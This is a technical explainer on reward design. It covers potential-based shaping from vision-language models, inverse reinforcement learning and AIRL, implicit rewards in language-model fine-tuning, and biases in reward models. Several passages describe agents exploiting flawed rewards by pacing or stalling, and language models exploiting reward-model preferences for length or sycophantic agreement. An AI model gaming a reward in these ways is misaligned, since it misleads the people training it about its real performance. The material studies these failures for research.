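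A useful progress estimate should also fall when an attempt goes wrong, even if the attempt started well. In an example from *Motus2* (2026), a robot has to put a phone in a box and close the lid. Predicted progress reaches 0.60 when the phone is inside and drops to −0.26 only after the robot has repeatedly failed to close the lid. Using predicted progress itself as the reward would keep rewarding the robot during the early failures, whereas if the reward were the change in predicted progress, the later drop would cancel everything the robot had gained. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) trains a model to predict the type of failure and whether the robot is recovering, as well as its progress.

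### A potential from a vision-language model

Using a progress estimate as a potential keeps the best policy the same even when the estimate is wrong, so designers should be able to use cheap, unreliable models to estimate progress. Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Their method needs no demonstrations, only a task reward and a sentence describing the goal, such as "Open a drawer."

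The agent first explores without help while the program saves images. Then, every 4,000 steps, the program picks 20 random pairs of saved images and asks the model which image in each pair is closer to the goal. A smaller network learns a score r for each image, so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

The potential is 0.9 × sigmoid(r), which lies between 0 and 0.9, and it is zero when the episode ends. The cap keeps the total reward for reaching the goal positive, because the task reward there is 1. After each score update, the program recalculates the shaping terms for all stored steps. A run of a million steps uses about 5,000 comparisons.

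Müller and Kudenko used small models that run on a single graphics card for seven robot-arm tasks, four from Meta-World and three in a simulated kitchen. For comparison, they added the learned score directly to the task reward at every step, which rewards the level of that score. The table shows how often the models' preferences were correct in a separate test, and how each method did compared with the task reward alone.

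| Task | Correct preferences | Used as a potential | Added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster learning | Faster learning |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster learning | Worse policies |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster learning | Worse policies |
| Button press | 59.4% | Faster learning | Worse policies |
| Window | 54.7% | Faster learning | Faster learning |
| Door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Below task reward |
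| Drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Below task reward |

On the last two tasks, the model did no better than always choosing the image in the same position, which would be right 49.5% of the time. On the window task, it chose the second image in 94% of comparisons, whatever the images showed. Asking about each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory answers would remove much of this bias, but would double the number of queries.

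Accuracy didn't predict when the direct reward would do harm. The direct reward helped on the window task, where 54.7% of preferences were correct, but led to worse policies on the top burner task, where 70.2% were correct. Where the errors fall probably matters more, since a few wrong preferences near the goal can give a state just short of it a higher reward than the goal itself. With the potential, such errors did no lasting harm on any of the seven tasks, though each result comes from only five training runs.

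Every episode in these tasks lasted a fixed 280 or 500 steps, and the agent received the task reward at each step that the object stayed in its goal position. The tasks therefore don't test whether the method prevents an agent from stalling to prolong an episode.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program that had the right answers but gave wrong ones at a chosen rate. On the door task, with 20 runs per setting, learning was clearly faster when at least 60% of the answers were right. When most answers were wrong, agents at first did worse than agents with only the task reward. But even the agents that got only wrong answers eventually learned the task and did better than those without shaping.

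The researchers suggest that the wrong potential may still have encouraged useful exploration. Another possible explanation is that the agents with shaping kept their last 200,000 steps for training, while those without it kept up to a million. The vision-language model's judgement may therefore not have contributed to the small gains on the door and drawer tasks.

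## Inferring the reward behind the demonstrations

Rewards for similarity or progress depend on how closely an agent follows what the demonstrator did. With inverse reinforcement learning, a designer instead tries to infer a reward that captures what the demonstrator wanted. An agent trained on that reward should still cope if someone rearranges the room and copying the demonstrator's movements would fail. But behaviour alone never determines a reward, so every method needs assumptions about the demonstrator. If those assumptions are wrong, the inferred reward can be biased however good the recordings are.

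### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In the corridor, every demonstration walks straight from cell 2 to the goal. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal would explain this, but so would a reward of 1,000 or a penalty for every step to the left. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes all behaviours equally good.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that make a given behaviour optimal. If actions have predictable results, these rewards have the form

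r(s, a) = V(s) − γV(s′) − ζ(s, a)

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. V assigns any number to each state, and ζ is zero for the demonstrated actions and zero or more for all others. Setting both to zero everywhere gives the all-zero reward. The two V terms are a shaping term with −V as the potential, so they don't affect which behaviour is best. The demonstrations constrain only ζ, and all they establish is that no other action is better than the demonstrated one.

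Armstrong and Mindermann recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the earliest methods picked the reward under which the observed behaviour scored higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero reward but treats the demonstrator as nearly perfect. Most later methods use a model that allows for the demonstrator's mistakes.

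### The maximum-entropy model

In the maximum-entropy model, better behaviour is exponentially more likely. If actions have predictable results, the probability that the demonstrator takes a particular route is

P(route) ∝ exp(β × return of the route)

where β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. At β = 0 all routes are equally likely, and at a very high β the demonstrator almost always takes the best one. The name comes from the fact that, of all behaviours with the same average return, this one is the most random. The program searches for the reward that makes the recordings most probable. The all-zero reward now fits badly, because a demonstrator with nothing to gain would choose left or right at random and take ten steps right in a row only once in 1,024 attempts.

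Researchers often apply the model to single actions, in one of two versions. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and then acting perfectly. In the *maximum causal entropy* version, Q instead accounts for the randomness in the demonstrator's later actions.

In cell 11 of the corridor, stepping right is worth 1 and stepping left is worth 0.98. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would step right only 50.5% of the time. To step right 99% of the time in every cell, it would need a β of about 250. A β of 1 with a goal reward of 250 would produce the same behavior, so the two can't be told apart from the data. This ambiguity is harmless because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies.

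The model assumes that mistakes are random, and rarer the worse they are. But people also repeat the same mistake. Suppose the corridor's demonstrator always takes one step left before setting off. At β = 250 the chance of that step is about 1%, so random error can't plausibly explain a hundred recordings that all start this way. The program will infer that cell 1 is rewarding. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes distort the inference in this way.

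### What unlimited data can't settle

Even if the model is right, unlimited recordings don't fully determine the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that under both versions of the model, such recordings determine the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

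Perfect demonstrations show which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. When a demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse that action is. A slightly unreliable demonstrator is therefore more informative than a perfect one, provided the mistakes follow the assumed model.

The remaining candidate rewards all have the same best policies, so the choice between them doesn't matter if the agent will act in the same environment with the same discount factor. It can matter a lot if the environment changes. Suppose the floor in cell 11 is slightly slippery, so a step right reaches the goal nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a reward of 0.9 for each attempt both average 0.9 per attempt, so we can't distinguish them from any behaviour on this floor.

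Now suppose the floor gets more slippery, so that only one attempt in ten succeeds. With γ = 0.99, the reward for reaching the goal makes cell 11 worth 0.92, slightly less than before. The reward for attempts makes it worth 8.3, because the agent collects 0.9 every time it slips. Given the choice, an agent with this inferred reward would take a slippery approach over a dry one, because it now has an incentive to stall that wasn't visible in the original corridor.

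Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any average value. The proof uses rewards that depend on which state the agent reaches. Rewards that depend only on the current state and action leave less freedom, but they have a different problem, which AIRL tries to solve.

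A constant added to the reward at every step also can't be detected from behaviour in an endless task, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It becomes a problem when the inferred reward is then used in a task that does end. If that reward included an extra 0.1 per step, pacing in the corridor would be worth 10 and walking to the goal about 1.9.

### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping term

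When adversarial imitation succeeds, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and its score says nothing about the task. AIRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), gets around this by building the discriminator from parts:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy assigns to the action, and the program already has this value. The program trains two networks, g for the reward and h for the potential. If D is 1/2, exp(f) equals π(a | s), so f is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action. With β = 1, that logarithm equals the true reward plus a shaping term under the maximum causal entropy model. The aim is for g to learn the reward and h to account for the shaping term.

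Nothing guarantees this if g can depend on the action, because g can then absorb the shaping term. If we shape the corridor's task reward with the ideal potential, which is the return available from each cell, every step right earns 0, a step left from cell 1 into the pit earns −0.90, and every other step left earns about −0.02. An agent trained on this reward walks to the goal. But if someone swaps the controls so that the command "right" moves the agent left, that command still earns 0, and the agent follows it into the pit.

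AIRL prevents this by making g depend only on the state. The paper proves that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets one further condition, then g equals the true reward up to a constant and gives the same optimal policies whatever effects the actions have. The restriction to states is unavoidable, since a reward that works under all possible dynamics can't depend on the action. This excludes many real objectives, such as saving energy, where the reward has to depend on the action.

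The further condition is that all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The corridor fails this condition because every move switches the agent between even and odd cells, so no chain connects an even cell to an odd one.

A reward of 0.99 for each step that starts in an even cell and −1 for each that starts in an odd cell therefore goes undetected. From cell 2, these amounts cancel every two steps once discounted, so they don't change the return for reaching either exit or for pacing. If a later version of the corridor let the agent stand still, it could stay in cell 2 and earn 0.99 at every step, or 99 in total. Letting the demonstrator stand still in the original recordings would fix this, because the agent could then reach both an even and an odd cell from the same place.

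According to the documentation for the imitation software library, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the expert's policy must be random to some degree. An action the expert never takes has a log-probability of minus infinity, which f can't match. The econirl library's *AIRL* calls the claim that AIRL recovers the reward "narrow", and its validated test case uses a reward that depends only on the state.

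The rewards that current programs recover also fall short of the theory. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained new agents from scratch on rewards learned by common deep imitation methods. The agents consistently fell short of optimal behaviour, even in the environment the demonstrations came from. Older methods solve the whole reinforcement learning problem each time they update the reward, so the final reward has already trained a complete policy. Newer ones, including GAIL and AIRL, save time by updating the reward and the policy together in small steps, but this doesn't ensure that the final reward can train a policy from scratch. It may only be good at correcting an agent that is already nearly expert.

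Sapora and colleagues got better results by combining several reward models, occasionally resetting the policy, and using a more stable training objective. They also searched for a potential that would help a new agent learn quickly, because the usual objective compares the expert's return with the agent's, which cancels out the shaping terms. A designer who only wants a good policy can ignore this problem, but anyone who plans to reuse the reward should first train at least one new agent on it.

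### A demonstrator who discounts differently

Suppose a demonstrator uses a discount factor of 0.8 and can have a prize worth 1 now or a prize worth 3 in ten steps. The later prize is worth 3 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.32 to them now, so they take the first. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that the later prize's value times 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 is less than 1, and so concludes that the prize is worth less than 1.11, when it is worth 3.

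More recordings don't necessarily expose the error. If the delay varies, this demonstrator will wait four steps for the larger prize but not five. With a discount factor of 0.99, this behavior implies that the prize is worth between 1.04 and 1.05, so the observer's estimate is more precise but still wrong. An agent trained on it would choose a reward of 1.2 over the larger prize, even if both were available immediately.

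In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless. The table gives the result for each model the observer might use, assuming unlimited data.

| What the observer gets wrong | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum causal entropy | Perfectly optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How random the demonstrator is | Harmless | Harmless | No guarantee |
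| How the demonstrator chooses, if the best action is always the most likely | Best policies stay the same | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| The discount factor | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| How actions change the environment | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the most robust. It works for any demonstrator who takes every action occasionally and a best action most often, though the inferred reward may then rank suboptimal policies wrongly. The model of a perfect demonstrator is not robust to any errors.

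The two researchers presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can produce an inferred reward that ranks policies in a way almost unrelated to the true ranking.

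In the corridor, suppose the demonstrator discounts at 0.98, the observer assumes 0.99, and the inferred reward includes a shaping term with a potential of 100 in cell 5. The observer considers this term harmless. At 0.98, though, the agent gets 99 for stepping into cell 5 and −100 for stepping out, which is discounted to −98. Each visit therefore yields a net reward of 1, as much as reaching the goal, so the agent will step in and out forever.

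A potential of 100 is an implausible inference from someone walking down a corridor, and a method that prefers small rewards would probably avoid it. The theorem shows only that bad cases exist. The two researchers say that ruling out some rewards in advance might remove these cases, provided the true reward isn't ruled out too.

Their proof that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can cause a huge error in the inferred reward needs a similar qualification, because the recordings in their example contain little information about the reward. Someone who barely wants to reach the goal and someone who barely wants to avoid it both walk almost at random, so a small sampling error can make one look like the other.

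Experiments are more encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes tests by Chan and colleagues (2021) with many models of human behaviour from psychology. The wrong model could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even though the theory can't guarantee how much it will help.

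### Goals or irrationality

If the observer doesn't know how the demonstrator plans either, it has to infer both the planning and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour isn't enough to separate the two, even if the observer prefers simple explanations. They treat a person as a reward plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The table gives five pairs of planner and reward for the corridor.

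| What the demonstrator wants | How the demonstrator plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the goal | Takes the best route |
| Nothing | Walks right, whatever the reward |
| To take each recorded step for its own sake | Takes the most rewarding next step and looks no further |
| To avoid each recorded step | Takes the least rewarding next step and looks no further |
| To avoid the goal | Takes the worst possible route |

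All five predict the recorded walk exactly. Watching the same person in more places may not help, because a strange planner can account for the behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that if nothing is known about the planner, then whatever an agent does for this person, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

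Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the second, third and fourth rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a pair's planner on its reward generates the behaviour, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in those three rows take only a few extra lines of code once the behaviour is known, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

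A realistic account of human planning would need to include the size of thousands of biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The preference for simplicity therefore favours the strange explanations over the realistic one.

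This last step is the weakest, because Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and program length depends on the programming language. But the fifth row only adds two minus signs to the first row, so even without this step, simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

For plain imitation, any of the five rewards would work if the agent also used the planner inferred with it. In practice, designers keep the reward but replace the planner with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a reward that was right for the inferred planner can be badly biased for the new agent. The reward in the third row is 1 for each recorded step and 0 for everything else. The short-sighted planner in that row walks to the goal, but an agent with γ = 0.99 would pace back and forth because it could collect the same rewards repeatedly. With the rewards in the last two rows,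 that agent would avoid the goal altogether.

### Supplying the missing information

People constantly judge what others want and when they are irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They propose giving the program a few such assumptions and letting it infer the rest from data. For example, it might assume that people are usually close to rational.

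Some researchers build known biases into the model. Most methods assume that people discount future rewards by the same factor at each step, but experiments suggest that people discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones. Evans and colleagues (2016) inferred preferences with a model that approximates this pattern, and Singh and colleagues (2018) allowed for different attitudes to risk. This approach works only for biases that someone has already identified and measured.

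A program can also learn the demonstrator's biases from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in two ways. In one, the program learned from the demonstrator's behaviour in tasks where the reward was known. In the other, it started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Both methods add an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument leaves out, so they don't contradict it. Skalse and Abate report that the approach had significant practical difficulties.

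Other kinds of feedback can narrow down the reward further. Suppose a person compares clips of behaviour and makes more mistakes when two clips have similar returns. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every step that can occur. The result depends on the exact pattern of mistakes, and it assumes that clips of any length, including empty ones, can be compared.

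If the two clips in every comparison have the same length, a constant bias added to the reward at each step cancels out, so it can't be detected from the comparisons. This constant matters when episodes vary in length, so a team that plans to use the reward in such episodes should include comparisons between clips of different lengths.

Demonstrations from several environments also help to identify the reward. If someone still walks to the goal after the controls have been swapped, they evidently don't just like pressing "right". Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of feedback from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so a second environment may add more than a second kind of feedback. But even with a second environment, the observer can't distinguish the person's goals from their irrationality without assuming something about how the person plans.

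### Why a shorter horizon can help

The results on wrong discount factors suggest that a designer should match the demonstrator's as closely as possible. Xu and colleagues found that, with limited recordings, a lower discount factor often works better. They judge a reward by the behaviour it produces at the discount factor used to infer it, and measure how much return that behaviour loses compared with the expert's. With high probability, the loss is at most

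R(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(log(|S| |Π| / 2δ) / 2N)

where R is the largest possible reward, γ₀ the expert's discount factor, γ the one used for learning, N the number of recorded state-action pairs and |S| the number of states. |Π| is the number of different policies that could be best at γ, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

The first part of the error comes from planning less far ahead than the expert, and it disappears when γ equals γ₀. The second part comes from having few recordings, and it grows with γ. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards matter, and under the paper's assumptions only one policy can be best. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy can be best under some reward, so a program with little data can easily fit the recordings and still be wrong everywhere else. The best value of γ is often between these extremes.

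The bound explains the direction of the effect but not its size. For a grid of 100 cells with 100 recorded pairs, an expert discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 99% of the largest possible loss for every γ. The case for a shorter horizon therefore depends on experiments.

Xu and colleagues tested two standard methods, one based on maximum entropy, on four kinds of grid world with ten random environments each. The experts used a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers counted the cells where the learned policy and the expert chose different actions. For both methods, the best discount factor was below 0.99 on all four tasks and with every amount of data tested.

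The best value changed with the number of recordings. It was fairly high when there were very few, because planning ahead let the program extend the recorded actions to cells it hadn't seen. It fell as recordings were added and overfitting became the main problem, then rose again once there was enough data to prevent overfitting.

A designer can find a good discount factor without knowing the expert's. Xu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the demonstrations and inferred a reward from the rest at each of 20 discount factors. They kept the discount factor whose policy best predicted the demonstrations they had set aside. This did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's behaviour, and better than using the expert's true discount factor of 0.99.

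These experiments don't contradict the results of Skalse and Abate, because the aims are different. Xu and colleagues wanted the agent to act like the expert in the same environment, and they counted mismatched actions, whether or not the mismatch mattered. A method can match actions well at a short horizon without learning what the expert wanted. With plentiful data, one of their two methods made few errors even at very low discount factors, where it was essentially copying single steps.

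A reward inferred with a short horizon should be used only with that horizon, because a more far-sighted agent may collect more reward by looping than by finishing the task. Anyone who publishes or reuses an inferred reward should therefore record the discount factor with it.

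## Rewards for language models trained from examples

Language models also learn from demonstrations, which are example answers written by people or stronger models. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. An answer ends when the model produces an end marker, so episodes vary in length. The model can therefore learn to prefer long or short answers for reasons unrelated to their quality.

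### The implicit reward in fine-tuning

*Supervised fine-tuning* makes each token of an example answer more probable, given the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning, and nobody writes a reward for it. But *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fine-tuning updates can be read as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer y itself, and the program makes y more probable in proportion to its reward. In fine-tuning, the program always pushes towards the example answer y*, however rarely the model would write it. To get the same average update from the model's own answers, the reward would have to be

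r(y) = 1/π(y*) if y = y*, and 0 otherwise

where π(y*) is the probability that the model writes y*. An example that the model would write half the time has an implicit reward of 2, and one that it would write once in a thousand attempts has an implicit reward of 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that this emphasis on improbable answers makes training unstable and leads the model to memorise examples.

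Their correction, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), multiplies each token's update by the model's current probability p for that token. This one-line code change cancels the 1/p, so every example token has an implicit reward of 1.

The network computes a score for each token, then converts the scores to probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the example token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, while DFT raises it by an amount proportional to p(1 − p).

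| Probability of the example token | Push in ordinary fine-tuning | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on a token never exceeds 1, even when the implicit reward is very large, because the large reward only offsets how rarely the model would write that token. In practice, DFT mostly ignores tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

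Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) works well for mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after DFT. The other four models also did better with DFT, though LLaMA-3.2-3B reached only 4.7%.

On factual questions, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A fact that the model hasn't learned consists of tokens to which it assigns low probability, and DFT barely trains on those. A later method, *GFT* (2026), applies the same weight only to tokens below a chosen probability. More likely tokens get their full weight back, but unfamiliar ones still get little.

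The theory only partly explains DFT's success. The implicit reward applies to whole answers, so the matching correction would multiply the update by the probability of the whole answer. When Wu and colleagues tried this, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8%, about the same as with no training. The probability of a whole answer is too small for this to work. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of less than one in a billion. The token-by-token version fits the theory only if we treat each token as a separate one-step task that starts from text the expert wrote. Because each task starts from the expert's text, the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

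Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, find a different implicit reward in the same training. For an answer y, it is

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a difference between state values

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and β is a positive constant. If fine-tuning makes an answer ten times as probable, the first term is 2.3β. The difference between state values plays the same role as a potential-based shaping term.

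Their derivation starts from an objective that penalises the model for moving away from π₀. In ordinary fine-tuning, that penalty becomes a constant, so it doesn't affect the updates or keep the model close to π₀. The simplest remedy they propose is a lower learning rate. In the best case, this raised a model's win rate on an instruction-following test from 15.6% to 21.5%, measured after further training on preferences. They also derived objectives that keep the penalty, which raised win rates by up to 4 points. The improvement from a lower learning rate is useful, but it is weak evidence for the theory, since smaller steps would also help if the usual rate were simply too high.

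The two analyses assign different rewards to the same updates. An implicit reward therefore describes what fine-tuning does, and we shouldn't assume it shows what the people who wrote the examples wanted.

### Learning a reward from worked solutions

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) compares each example answer with one sampled from the current model, which supervised fine-tuning does not do. For each question, the method makes the example answer more probable and the sampled answer less probable. Once the model writes like the expert, these two changes cancel on average.

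Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and train a discriminator, as in adversarial imitation learning. Their method, R-AIRL, learns to score the tokens of a worked solution:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each question.
2. The program sorts solutions into good and bad. The good set contains the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the expert's final answer. The bad set contains the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's with errors added, such as a flipped plus sign.
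3. The discriminator learns to tell the sets apart and gives each token it scores a probability D of belonging to the good set.
4. The AIRL formula, log D − log(1 − D), turns D into a reward, which the program clips to a fixed range.
5. The program averages the rewards over each solution and updates the model with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). This algorithm makes a solution more probable if it scored above the average for its question and less probable if it scored below.

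Averaging in the last step removes a problem that the same formula causes for robots. If every token's reward rises by a constant c, every solution's average also rises by c, and the comparison within the group cancels it. The constant therefore can't make the model write longer or shorter solutions.

Averaging the reward over tokens can still favour padding. Suppose a solution has 90 correct tokens with a reward of 1 each and 10 mistaken ones with a reward of −5 each, for an average of 0.4. Adding 100 harmless tokens with a reward of 1 each raises the average to 0.7 without fixing the mistake.

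Fanconi and colleagues tried scoring only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. The table shows percent accuracy for two of their three models on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on harder questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). The last column shows the results of rewarding correct final answers directly.

| Model and test | Fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th | Every token | Correct answer |
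|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |

Scoring only the last token beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and test, including a set of medical questions. The advantage was large on GSM8K, but most other differences were within the margins of error. Scoring every token was much less reliable. In some runs the learned reward rose while accuracy didn't, so a designer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the reward.

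Clipping made little difference. In tests on a smaller Llama model, accuracy was 58% without clipping and between 52% and 58% with five clipping ranges, with no clear pattern. Accuracy was 54% with the range that allowed no negative rewards, a restriction that could have created a survival bias in a robot.

How the program sorted solutions mattered far more. When it put all the expert's solutions in one set and all the model's in another, a small Qwen model reached only 31% on GSM8K. Moving the model's solutions into the expert's set when their final answers matched raised this to 56%. Without that step, the discriminator can tell the sets apart by recognising the expert's writing style.

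This also means that much of the signal comes from checking final answers. Fanconi and colleagues stress that their method needs no external verifier, but when the expert's final answers are correct, a designer can compare the model's answers with them directly. Rewarding correct answers did better than the best version of R-AIRL in all nine combinations. The learned reward is more interesting for tasks where answers are hard to compare, but these experiments didn't include any.

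The learned reward also has uses outside training. When the researchers sampled 16 solutions and kept the one with the highest learned reward, accuracy was higher than with a random choice in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the Qwen model that had done badly with every token scored, but its accuracy was still lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. In another test, they planted one error in each correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With every token scored, the drop was within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. The planted errors were the same kinds the discriminator had trained on, so errors that a model makes by itself may be harder to find.

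### Dividing the update by the length of the answer

Even when a reward is correct, the learning algorithm can add a length bias. GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average for a group of answers to the same question, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

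The original algorithm divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in it. If a wrong answer gets a total penalty of 1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.001 for one of 1,000. The model unlearns each token of the long answer more slowly, so its wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger update.

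Dr. GRPO, a correction from 2025, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Every token in a wrong answer then gets the same penalty, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. In the original experiments, wrong answers became considerably shorter, while accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

This length bias can arise with any source of reward, including a discriminator trained on demonstrations. R-AIRL's averaging of rewards doesn't prevent it, because that average only determines the advantage, and the program introduces the bias afterwards if it divides the update by length.

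### Reward models trained on comparisons

All the fine-tuning and reasoning results above come from demonstrations. Developers of chat assistants often use preferences instead. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly.

Each answer gets a single score, so no constant builds up with every token. The biases come from the data instead. If raters tended to prefer long answers, for example, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. This differs slightly from a formula that favours long episodes whatever the data contains, but the language model can exploit both in the same way.

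Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one based on the DeBERTa network. To test for length bias, they paired an incorrect solution to a maths problem with a correct one, and then with a wordier version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect solutions 184 and the wordy versions 477. The table shows how often each reward model gave the correct solution the higher score. The last column shows the result after a correction described below.

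| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model couldn't recognise correct solutions and preferred long ones. The recent models preferred short ones, probably because their developers overcorrected when choosing training data to remove the preference for length. A small language model wrote the wordy versions, so some of the lower scores may reflect clumsy writing as well as length.

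The other tests also found biases in all five models:

- *Overconfidence*: Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both answers were wrong, the models usually preferred the one without the doubt.
- *Style*: Scores depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the writing of a particular language model. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4.
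- *Order*: Accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. The older model favoured the last option, while the recent ones favoured the first over the last.

### Removing a bias inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues' correction changes the reward model's internal calculation without retraining it. Just before producing a score, the network represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect these lists for pairs of answers that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, such as wordy and concise solutions to the same problem. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction p, which they scale to length 1. They then replace h with

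h − α(p · h)p

where p · h measures how far h extends in that direction and α is usually 1. If h were just (3, 4) and p were (0, 1), the result would be (3, 0). The final score can then no longer depend on the second number.

This worked fairly well for length, as the table shows. It also nearly eliminated the average penalty for expressing doubt and reduced the order bias in some models. With several corrections combined, average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

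The correction for overconfidence also weakened a useful preference. A reward model that can recognise a correct answer should score the plain version above the hesitant one. On maths questions, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B did so 100% of the time before the correction and 67% afterwards.

The researchers don't expect a single direction to work for style, because the models' style preferences are entangled with the content of the answers. They had similar trouble with *sycophancy*, the tendency to prefer answers that agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. Removing the direction for agreement often also weakened the models' preference for agreeing with users who were right.

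### When removing one bias strengthens another

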